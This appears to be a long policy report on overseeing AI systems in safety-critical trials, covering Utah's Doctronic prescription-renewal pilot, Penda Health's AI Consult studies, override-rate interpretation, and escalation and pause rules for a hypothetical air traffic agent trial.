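Either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Otherwise it lasts 12 months from signing, and the Office may extend it once, by up to 12 more. The programme went live in mid-December 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), so nearly two months of the first term had passed before it had any patients. That term ended in late October 2026, and the pilot needs an extension to continue.

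### The three phases

Part 3C of Schedule B, which is Doctronic's own proposal and forms part of the agreement, sets out how doctors' review will shrink.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | If the AI wrongly approves a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | A doctor can stop it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | A doctor can correct it, but the patient may already be taking the drug |
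| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Probably no doctor sees it |

Press accounts of these phases conflict. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the AI handles that class alone. Drug Topics (2026) counts the first 250 requests. Healthesystems and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) correctly count the first 250 patients, and that total applies across all the drugs.

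The agreement sorts its drugs into nine groups, so reviewing 250 prescriptions per group would require at least 2,250 reviews before the AI handled every group alone. Counting patients instead of requests makes less difference, though 250 patients can produce more than 250 decisions because one patient may renew several drugs.

Accounts of phase two differ as well. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so it may have changed, but no amendment appears to be public. In April 2026 the state still described phase two as a stage in which clinicians review prescriptions soon after the AI issues them.

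The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews, but it needs a specific one. If a doctor finds a dangerous renewal the next morning, the pharmacy may be able to stop it before the patient collects the drug, but if doctors review cases in a batch at the end of the month, the patient may have finished a 30-day supply.

### Gates without numbers

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase. In phase one, Doctronic measures the share of requests the AI approves, the concordance rate (how often the AI and the reviewing doctor reach the same decision) and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. Phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed.

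None of these measures has a target. The agreement also doesn't specify who approves the move from one phase to the next. Read literally, it starts phase two with the 251st patient, whatever happened to the first 250. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds the condition that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins. This is better than a patient count alone, but without a definition of the term, outsiders can't tell whether Doctronic has met the condition.

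Utah has set numerical thresholds for another company, Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce lists the requirements as more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

The Legion gate at 250 requests requires more than 98% agreement, which allows at most four disagreements. An AI whose true agreement rate is 97% would pass by luck about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail the gate after the next 1,000 requests, because it would have about 30 disagreements and the limit is nine, but by then the pharmacies would already have received the renewals.

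### The first five months

Utah published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor, Fierce Healthcare reported. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed these cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate.

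Doctors agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the percentages look like this:

| AI's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agrees | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wants more information, second agrees with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor finds renewal appropriate on the information gathered | 22 |
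| Escalate | Doctor agrees | 193 |
| Escalate | Doctor considers it overly cautious | 87 |

The 91% covers only the renewals the AI recommended. Across all requests, the AI and the first doctor agreed in about 848 of 1,000 cases (85%). In most disagreements, the AI was more cautious than the doctor. This is the safer kind of error, although a needless escalation can delay a patient's medicine.

The number of requests behind the percentages doesn't appear to be public. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no figure. The pilot was still in phase one, so the results probably cover fewer than 250 patients, unless the Office has extended that phase. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would be about 86% to 94% with 250 requests, and about 78% to 97% with 50. A board needs to know the number of cases before it uses a percentage to decide whether a trial can move to the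 next phase.

Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, and Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). No later account appears to give the pilot's phase. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among four AI pilots in the state in October.

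### What 250 patients can rule out

Suppose the AI handles one request from each of 250 patients in phase one and makes no serious errors, meaning recommendations that could put somebody in hospital. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, the AI would make about 12 serious errors among the 1,000 patients in phase two, and doctors would find them only after it had issued the prescriptions. If phase two also produced no serious errors, the upper limit would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24%.

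These limits apply to the average request, but the danger is concentrated in a few drugs. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The agreement lists five drugs that prevent clots. If 12 of the 250 patients asked for one of these drugs and the AI made no serious errors with them, its serious error rate for these drugs could still be as high as 22%. With 192 drugs and 250 patients, many drugs may not come up at all. The rule that Becker's Hospital Review described, with a separate count for each drug class, would have been a better condition for moving to spot checks.

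What counts as an error also matters. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page of updates on the pilot, stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a doctor was checking every renewal, so any dangerous recommendation would probably have been stopped before it caused an incident. The decision to move to spot checks should therefore depend on how many dangerous recommendations the doctors stopped.

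The Office has some evidence on this from Doctronic, which used a published scale for medical risk to rate the cases in which its doctors and its AI disagreed. It rated them as "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". That is reassuring if the ratings are right, but they leave out any error that the doctor also missed, because it counts as an agreement.

### What agreement with doctors can prove

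The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, made this objection in a letter to the licensing board in June. It argued that concordance rates alone don't show that the AI is safe to use independently. It wants evaluators to check whether the AI misses important medical problems, and opposes autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe.

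The simplest reason for the objection is that the doctor judges the renewal from information the AI has gathered. Suppose a patient takes metformin for diabetes, and a test at another clinic last month showed worsening kidney function. The pharmacy database doesn't hold the result, and the patient doesn't mention it. The AI recommends renewal, the doctor reads the same answers and agrees, and the case raises the concordance rate. Both might have decided differently if they had seen the test result.

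In a memo on access to health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledges that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is the pilot's purpose. The office considers the risk limited, partly because the pilot's drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, and the office itself mentions kidney tests as relevant to that drug.

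Automation bias can also raise the concordance rate. Doctronic could measure this by asking some doctors to decide before they see the AI's answer, then comparing their agreement rate with that of doctors who see the answer first.

A high agreement rate can also mean that most requests were easy. If every patient who asked for a renewal should have had one, an AI that approved everything would agree with careful doctors 100% of the time. The Utah figures allow a rough check. If doctors would have renewed the prescriptions whose escalation they considered overcautious, they would have approved about 742 of every 1,000 requests. An AI that approved everything would then have scored 74%, compared with 91% for Doctronic's AI on the renewals it recommended. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, comes to about 0.61. The AI was therefore separating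 requests in much the same way as the doctors, but this can't establish whether the doctors were right.

The 97% figure is weaker evidence than the 91% because a second doctor reviewed a recommendation only when the first had questioned it. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The second doctors sided with the AI in about two thirds of these cases, but accepting two thirds at random would also have produced the 97% figure. A fairer procedure would also have a second doctor review a random sample of the renewals that the first doctor accepted, without being told the first doctor's decision.

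Disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong either. In Doctronic's earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI and the clinicians gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases. Where they differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's diagnosis 36.1% of the time. The company's own scientists wrote that study, and it covered new complaints, so it is weak evidence about renewals. Doctors often disagree with each other too. The people running the pilot need to know how often, because 91% agreement would be excellent if doctors agreed on 90% of the same requests, and worrying if they agreed on 99%.

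The doctors in the five-month results were also Doctronic's own. They know their employer wants to reach a phase that needs fewer of their reviews, which could make them less willing to disagree with the AI. There is no evidence that it did, and they questioned 9% of the AI's recommendations. A numerical gate such as Legion's adds to the pressure, because each disagreement brings the company closer to failing the gate. Using reviewers whom the company doesn't choose or pay would remove much of this problem. They should also have the patient's full medical record for at least some cases, since an independent doctor who sees only the chatbot's summary would miss the same kidney test.

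The state's main reply is that patients are safe for now. When the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's suspension in April, the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a licensed doctor reviews every refill in phase one, that each disagreement leads to further review, and that the Office can modify or cancel the pilot. It also invited the board to examine the concordance rates. This is a fair defence of phase one, but it doesn't answer the objection that those rates aren't enough to justify phase two. The Office has since begun an independent review, which could help answer that objection.

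The Office's stronger argument in its memo is that ordinary renewals aren't especially careful. Busy clinics often approve refill requests in a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. If Utah required the AI to see every patient's full record, it would hold Doctronic to a standard that many existing services don't meet. The Office is right that the AI should be compared with real doctors, not perfect ones. But supporting this argument requires measuring how often ordinary renewals are wrong, and the pilot's published results don't include that measurement.

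### What a sample misses

In phase three, doctors will review 5–10% of renewals each month. If they pick cases at random and review a share s, each error has a 1 − s chance of not being reviewed. The chance that they sample at least one of k errors is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. The table shows how many errors there must be for this chance to reach 95%.

| Share of renewals reviewed | Errors needed |
|---|---|
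| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

If doctors review 10% of renewals, 28 patients could receive a bad renewal and there would still be a slightly more than 5% chance that the reviews would catch none of the errors. This assumes that doctors recognise every error in the sample. If they recognise only half, reviewing 10% works no better than reviewing 5% perfectly, and 59 errors must occur before the chance of missing them all falls below 5%.

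Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and has a serious error rate of 0.24%, the highest rate compatible with finding no serious errors in 1,250 patients. It would make about 2.4 serious errors a month, and a 10% sample would have only about a one-in-five chance of including any of them. The chance of sampling at least one would reach 95% after about 29 errors, which would take about a year. A larger service would reach 29 errors sooner, but only because more patients would receive bad renewals each month.

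Sampling works much better for common problems than for rare ones. If doctors review 100 renewals a month and normally question about nine, they will quickly notice if the number rises to 20. Phase three can therefore show that the AI has become worse overall, but it is a poor way to find a rare, dangerous fault.

Doctors could find more of the dangerous errors with the same number of reviews. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 monthly renewals are for blood thinners. The doctors could review all 50, plus 50 chosen at random from the other 950. A bad renewal of a blood thinner would then always reach a doctor, instead of having a 10% chance of doing so, but an error with any other drug would be only about half as likely to appear in the sample. To estimate the overall error rate, the team would have to weight each group's error rate by its share of all renewals.

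The agreement includes other checks in phase three. For example, doctors analyse the cases that the AI escalated to a doctor every quarter, and an automated system reviews all conversations. But the quarterly analysis doesn't cover the most dangerous errors, which are renewals that the AI approved after missing a problem. Doctors will mostly stop seeing these cases.

### Changing the AI between stages

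Doctronic sees the overcautious escalations as something to fix. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The Office, however, welcomed overcaution in a new system in its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, and said of reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

Tuning can make the AI less safe while barely changing the concordance rate. Of the 1,000 requests above, the AI recommended 720 for renewal and escalated 280. Suppose the company adjusts it to approve 80 of the escalated requests. Doctors had considered 70 of those escalations overcautious, but the other ten patients did need a doctor. The AI now approves 800 requests, and the first doctor agrees with 725 of them. The concordance rate on approvals falls from 91.0% to 90.6%, a change too small to detect in a trial of this size. The share of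 requests that the AI approves rises from 72% to 80%, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

In phase one, a doctor could still catch those ten. In phase three, the pharmacy would receive all ten prescriptions, and doctors would review an average of one or fewer. The worst time to make the AI more permissive is therefore just before a gate, because patients would get a more permissive version than the one that produced the evidence.

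The agreement does little to prevent this. It provides for "continuous system optimization", which includes feeding clinical outcomes back into training, but it doesn't require the patient count to restart when the system changes. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned of such "scope creep". Once an organisation has adopted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

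Some changes shouldn't cancel the earlier evidence. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, which shouldn't affect how the AI handles the remaining drugs. The Office also proposed that the chatbot ask people on certain blood thinners about bleeding, recent surgery and new medicines, and escalate the request if they answer yes to any question. If the rest of the system stays the same, these questions can only reduce the number of renewals the AI approves, so the earlier results remain useful as a cautious guide.

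Access to health records is harder to judge. The memo recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share theirs, and the extra information should help. But the AI would then be reading laboratory reports and hospital notes that were not part of the earlier cases, and it might misread them. The earlier concordance rate doesn't measure how well the AI reads these records.

When a change makes the AI more permissive, earlier results are least informative about the requests it newly approves. The company can first run the new version on old requests and count how many justified escalations it would now approve, which is quick and puts no one at risk. However, the new version might ask questions that the old one didn't, and nobody knows how those patients would have answered. The company also needs to use requests that weren't used in the tuning, because an AI adjusted to fit a few dozen cases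 will look better on those cases than on new ones.

After that, doctors should review the newly approved kinds of request before the prescriptions go out, even if the rest of the service has moved to a later phase. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors affect fewer than 1% of these renewals, the company needs about 300 consecutive renewals without a serious error. If these renewals make up 8% of all requests, as in the example, that takes about 3,750 requests. The 250 patients in phase one would supply about 20 of the 300 renewals.

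Doctronic also hopes to extend the list once it has proved the system safe. Matt Pavelle, its other founder, mentioned diabetes medicines and GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic, and noted that the company had left out all injectables for safety. The pilot has no cases involving the excluded drugs, so doctors would have to review every case for each new drug at first, however well the AI had done with the others.

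## How problems are noticed and passed up

Rules for stopping a trial work only if evidence of a problem reaches the people who apply them. In the air traffic trial, the first evidence might be a single turn that looks slightly tight to one controller. Whether it reaches those people depends on what the trial team is monitoring and whom the controller is supposed to tell.

### Six signals and their blind spots

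| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Harm and near misses | Bad advice that happened to do no harm |
| Override rate | A change in how staff respond to the system | Whether the advice changed or the staff did |
| Unusual inputs | Traffic or patients unlike those in training | Wrong data that look ordinary |
| The system's own confidence | Cases that are hard for the system | Confident mistakes |
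| Complaints | Problems that patients or customers can see | Problems they can't see, or don't connect with the AI |
| Staff reports | Oddities that nobody planned to measure | Whatever staff overlook or prefer not to mention |

Some of these signals need work before a trial can use them. TEA Platform notes that a standard detector for unfamiliar inputs was designed for systems that sort things into categories, so engineers would have to adapt it for an agent that chooses actions. Complaints are almost useless as a signal in the air traffic trial because pilots may not know that an agent is involved.

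### Why an override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is easy to calculate because the trial's log already holds every recommendation and response, but it is hard to interpret. Hospitals have long used software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such warnings. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of them, and reviewers considered between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. A 90% override rate could therefore mean that doctors are sensibly dismissing useless warnings or that they are ignoring good ones.

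The reason is that the rate combines three quantities:

override rate = b × r + (1 − b) × g

Here b is the share of advice that is bad, r is the share of bad advice that staff reject, and g is the share of good advice that they reject. The table gives invented figures for five situations.

| Situation | b | r | g | Override rate | Bad advice accepted, per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
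| Starting point | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% | 2.0 |
| Better advice | 5% | 80% | 5% | 8.75% | 1.0 |
| Less scrutiny | 10% | 42.5% | 5% | 8.75% | 5.75 |
| Worse advice | 16% | 80% | 5% | 17% | 3.2 |
| New, warier shift | 10% | 80% | 10% | 17% | 2.0 |

If the share of advice that controllers reject falls from 12.5% to 8.75%, the advice may have improved, or controllers may have stopped checking it properly and be accepting nearly three times as much bad advice. If the share rises to 17%, the agent may have got worse, or a new shift may just distrust it.

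Seeded test cases, errors that the team plants on purpose, measure r directly. Airport security uses them routinely. X-ray machines occasionally add a picture of a bomb or another banned item to the image of a real bag, to test whether the officer spots it. Officers can be tested this way during ordinary work because missing a fake item harms nobody. A planted error on a live air traffic screen could cause a collision, so controllers have to be tested in a simulator.

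Seeded cases have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the added pictures look artificial, which may undermine the test. Measuring a catch rate reliably also takes enough seeded cases. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data for this reason, and using a large library of representative items.

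Independent re-review measures the quality of the advice. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, researchers checked 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys. They didn't know how often each prescriber overrode warnings, so that couldn't sway their judgement. But a trial also needs to re-review advice that staff accepted, because the dangerous errors are there. A random sample of 200 accepted recommendations would contain about two bad ones if the override rate fell to 8.75% because the advice improved, and about 13 if it fell because controllers stopped checking.

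*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't reviewing it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about AI agents inside technology companies, proposes counting the planted flaws that get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. This tests the whole chain, including cases that never reach a person.

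### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tracked in unusual detail how its staff respond to AI warnings. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and returns a colour, but the clinician makes every decision. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice that the clinician can choose to open, and red is a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

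Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied an AI decision-support tool across nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between late January and mid-April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians access to the tool, so 57 had it and 49 did not. For those without access, the tool ran in shadow mode, recording its warnings without showing them. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powers the tool, funded the study and helped analyse it.

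Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final response on any part of the visit was red. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings was making little difference. Penda couldn't tell from the rate alone whether clinicians hadn't seen the warnings, hadn't read them, or had good reasons to disagree.

Penda's staff reviewed the red warnings and found most of them sound, which suggested a problem with how clinicians were using the tool. They watched clinicians at work and found that the software often responded too slowly and that some clinicians wrote their notes late, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and colleagues coached one another. Penda also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with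 their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

Part of this fall came from clinicians making fewer mistakes in the first place. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, also rated a sample of visits. In the main study period, after Penda made its changes, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could have been chance.

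The colours were an imperfect guide to quality. The doctors found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's final colour for treatment was red, but also in 34% of visits that ended in green. Some of this reflects disagreement among the doctors, whose agreement on treatment errors was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22). Even so, a green result was weak evidence that the treatment was right, and some clinicians who left a warning in red were probably correct. Ranking staff by how often they clear warnings could discourage justified disagreement with the tool.

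Complaints and staff reports revealed far less than the doctors' review. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of the visits they rated in the comparison group. Over the same ten weeks, there were 12 patient safety reports across both groups. Most of the errors probably did no serious harm, but the gap shows that a small number of reports is weak evidence that errors are rare. Patients were no better at detecting errors. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

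Two of the 12 reports concerned patients who died. One patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had access to AI Consult. The tool had produced several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the rollout, when red warnings didn't always appear and Penda wasn't yet recording acknowledgements. The other patient was a young adult with chest pain, in the comparison group. The tool had recorded several red warnings in shadow mode, where the clinician couldn't see them. A team running a shadow trial should therefore decide beforehand whether anyone will read urgent warnings as they arrive, and what that person may do about them.

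Two other studies show the value of independent review. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of the tool. Of 115 actively harmful recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes, even though clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62% of all cases. Penda's own earlier audit of 100 cases, 99 of which it could assess, had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of recommendations had been harmful, as in the later study, the chance of finding none in those 99 cases would have been about one in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, unless the tool had changed in the meantime.

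A randomised trial with 103 clinicians and more than 9,000 patients followed from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and death. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit to patients. It was also too small to provide much evidence about rare harm, since detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

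A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored 23.2%. The override rate was therefore about 80% if partly following a warning counts as an override, and 23% if it does not. The air traffic trial would likewise need to decide whether a controller who accepts a turn but changes its angle has overridden the advice. The panel considered the clinicians' responses justified in only 28.4% of cases, so the problem was mostly in how clinicians used the warnings.

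### Four levels of escalation

An escalation path is the fixed route by which a case or concern reaches someone with the authority to act on it. Each level needs a trigger, a named recipient, a time limit and a default action if nobody answers. The table shows how four levels might work in the air traffic trial.

| Level | Trigger | Recipient | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
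| Case to a human expert | Traffic is outside the agent's tested limits, or its data fail a check | Controller in charge of the sector | None: advice disappears at once | Controller works without advice |
| Operator to safety officer | Controller switches off the agent, or doubts two recommendations in one session | Safety officer on duty, or the shift supervisor | One minute | Agent stays off, or the controller switches it off |
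| Trial team to board | Suspected fault, statistical alarm, or cluster of similar overrides | Board's chair, or a named deputy | 24 hours | Trial pauses until the board replies |
| Organisation to regulator | Near miss, or a fault that could affect other users | Named CAA official, or a duty officer | Same day | Trial stays paused, and NATS warns other users itself |

If nobody responds at any level, the agent stays off or is switched off. In other trials, doing nothing may not be the safe default. If Utah's prescription chatbot refers a request to a doctor on a Friday evening and nobody replies, a patient could run out of an antidepressant that is dangerous to stop suddenly. A better default there might be to provide an emergency supply for a few days.

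At the Kenyan randomised trial's equivalent of the third level, investigators had to report every serious adverse event to the independent safety board within 48 hours of learning about it. The board could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. Escalation to the fourth level can be much faster. When the flight data system at the London centre failed on 8 September 2026, NATS's chief executive told senior officials at the transport department and the CAA at 13:25 that a major incident was under way (NATS, 2026). The law sets reporting deadlines, but an organisation can always report earlier.

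An escalated message has to be acknowledged as well as sent. The infant's case in Nairobi shows why the log should record when the recipient acknowledged the message, and why an unacknowledged message should go to the deputy automatically. Staff also need a way to bypass anyone who might block a concern. For example, a controller whose supervisor keeps dismissing reports of tight turns should be able to take them straight to the board.

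### A stale radar feed, minute by minute

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and on course to cross at right angles. Each flies at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. At 14:00 both are 48 miles from the crossing point, which they will reach together at 14:06. If one turns to pass behind the other, the closest they come is roughly √2 × d × sin(θ/2), where d is each aircraft's distance from the crossing point when the turn begins and θ is the angle of the turn. They must stay at least 5 miles apart. The agent and the controller's screen receive radar data through separate links.

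| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent recommends a 10-degree turn, which would leave 5.9 miles between the aircraft. Its radar link then freezes, and the software keeps giving it the last known positions. |
| 14:01 | The controller is busy with other traffic. The agent repeats its advice every six seconds, so the advice looks current. Its confidence is steady and the traffic looks familiar, so there is no alarm. |
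| 14:02 | The controller turns to the two aircraft, now 32 miles from the crossing point. The recommended turn would leave only 3.9 miles. It looks too shallow on the live screen, so the controller orders 20 degrees, which leaves more than 7. |
| 14:03 | The agent still recommends the 10-degree turn, although the aircraft has already turned. The controller switches the agent off and tells the safety officer. |
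| 14:04 | The safety officer acknowledges the call, checks that the controller's own radar is live, and finds that the agent's data are four minutes old. |
| 14:05 | The shift supervisor limits new traffic entering the sector and sends a second controller to help. |
| 14:10 | The sector is running normally under manual control. An engineer saves the logs. |
| 14:25 | The radar link recovers by itself. The agent stays off, because nobody knows why the link froze. |
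| 15:00 | The safety officer reports the pause to the board's chair and the CAA's observer. |

Most of the signals would not have revealed this fault. The aircraft stayed apart, the agent's confidence was normal, and every position it received was plausible. The log would show one changed recommendation, which could easily be mistaken for a controller's preference. A less attentive controller might have accepted the turn.

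A simple automatic check, requiring no understanding of the neural network, would have caught the fault much sooner. If the software had compared the time of the latest radar position with the clock and removed the advice after 12 seconds, the controller would not have seen the stale recommendation at 14:02.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides response time into three intervals, from action to flag, flag to review, and review to fix. Here the flag took three minutes and the review another minute, but the controller could switch off the agent without permission, so the fix came before the review. Waiting for the safety officer would have left the bad advice on the screen for another minute, during which each aircraft would have flown 8 miles.

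Manual control works as a fallback only if the controller's own data are sound. If one frozen link had fed both the agent and the screen, switching off the agent would have left the controller directing aircraft from old positions. The right response would then be to switch to a back-up radar system and reduce traffic. NATS did this in a real radar-related failure in July 2025 (Topham, 2025, *Air traffic control failure an isolated incident, says UK minister after meeting*). The system was fully operational 65 minutes after staff reported the problem, according to AP's *UK authorities and airlines demand answers from air traffic control operator*, but the disruption led to more than 150 cancelled flights.

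### Who may pause and who may restart

The power to halt a trial can be given to some people and not others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example in which AI evaluates job applicants. The person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation, but only the people who oversee the system or its compliance with the rules can stop it. That may be adequate for recruitment, where correcting a bad recommendation can wait a few hours. A controller has only minutes, so they need the power to stop the agent as well as ignore it.

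The case for letting many people pause a trial depends on how the harm from continuing despite a real fault compares with the harm from pausing unnecessarily. Let p be the chance that a suspected fault is real, H the harm from continuing if it is, and C the harm from pausing if it isn't. Pausing is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C. If H is 99 times C, anyone who thinks there is more than a 1% chance of a real fault should pause.

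Suppose the controller, the safety officer and the shift supervisor each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a fault. If any one of them can pause the agent, the chance of a pause is 87.5%. If two have to agree, it falls to 50%. In practice people miss some of the same faults, so the advantage of letting one person act is smaller, but it remains.

The same arithmetic is a reason to limit who can restart the agent. Suppose five people each have a 20% chance of wrongly believing that the engineers have fixed a fault. If any of them can restart the agent, there is a 67% chance that somebody will do so too early. If two named people must agree, the chance is 4%. A restart is also rarely urgent, so there is time to look at evidence. If a pause had an obvious and harmless cause, such as a controller pressing the wrong button, the safety officer and an engineer could restart the agent together.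 If a fault is suspected, the board should decide.

The main objection to letting many people pause is that they will raise false alarms. If each of the three has a 1% chance per session of pausing without good reason, they will cause an unnecessary pause about once every 34 sessions. That seems tolerable, but people who face frequent false alarms learn to ignore real ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 warnings about 20 medicines and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen types of warning that doctors often overrode, so the figure doesn't describe warnings in general, but it shows how unreliable a neglected alarm can become. A trial team should record the reason for every pause and fix alarms that are usually wrong, without penalising the people who responded to them.

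The harm a false alarm does depends on how well people can work without the system. In August 2023, NATS's flight-planning software received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan included the code DVL, used for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software confused the two, calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it, and shut itself down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The back-up system then processed the same plan and shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

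The failure didn't directly cause any reported safety incidents, according to the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), but it affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 in a typical busy hour with the software. The centre had only seven terminals for manual entry, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans that the software rejected.

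Pausing an adviser during a trial should be far less disruptive, because controllers can already do the whole job themselves. This advantage disappears if managers respond to a successful trial by reducing staff or accepting more traffic. Until the trial ends, each session should have enough controllers to handle its traffic without the adviser.

### Why staff stay silent

A power to pause is of little use if people are afraid to use it. A controller who reports that the agent gave bad advice may also have to admit accepting it. Others may keep quiet because nothing went wrong, because they can't explain what bothered them, or because nobody replied to their last report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when an organisation measures staff by how much work they get through, overriding a system should not harm anyone's career. Otherwise, people may approve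 whatever they are shown. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight", because the records show a review but nobody could have challenged the system in practice.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976 the US set up a confidential reporting system to spread such warnings. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations, except when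 a crime or accident is involved.

European and UK aviation law also includes the principle of "just culture", which means that front-line staff shouldn't be punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but can be punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations. Denmark's experience suggests that fear had kept people from reporting problems. After a 2001 law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment, their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection can't explain the whole increase. The increase also doesn't mean that Danish airspace had become more dangerous, so a trial board should be careful about treating a rise in reports as bad news.

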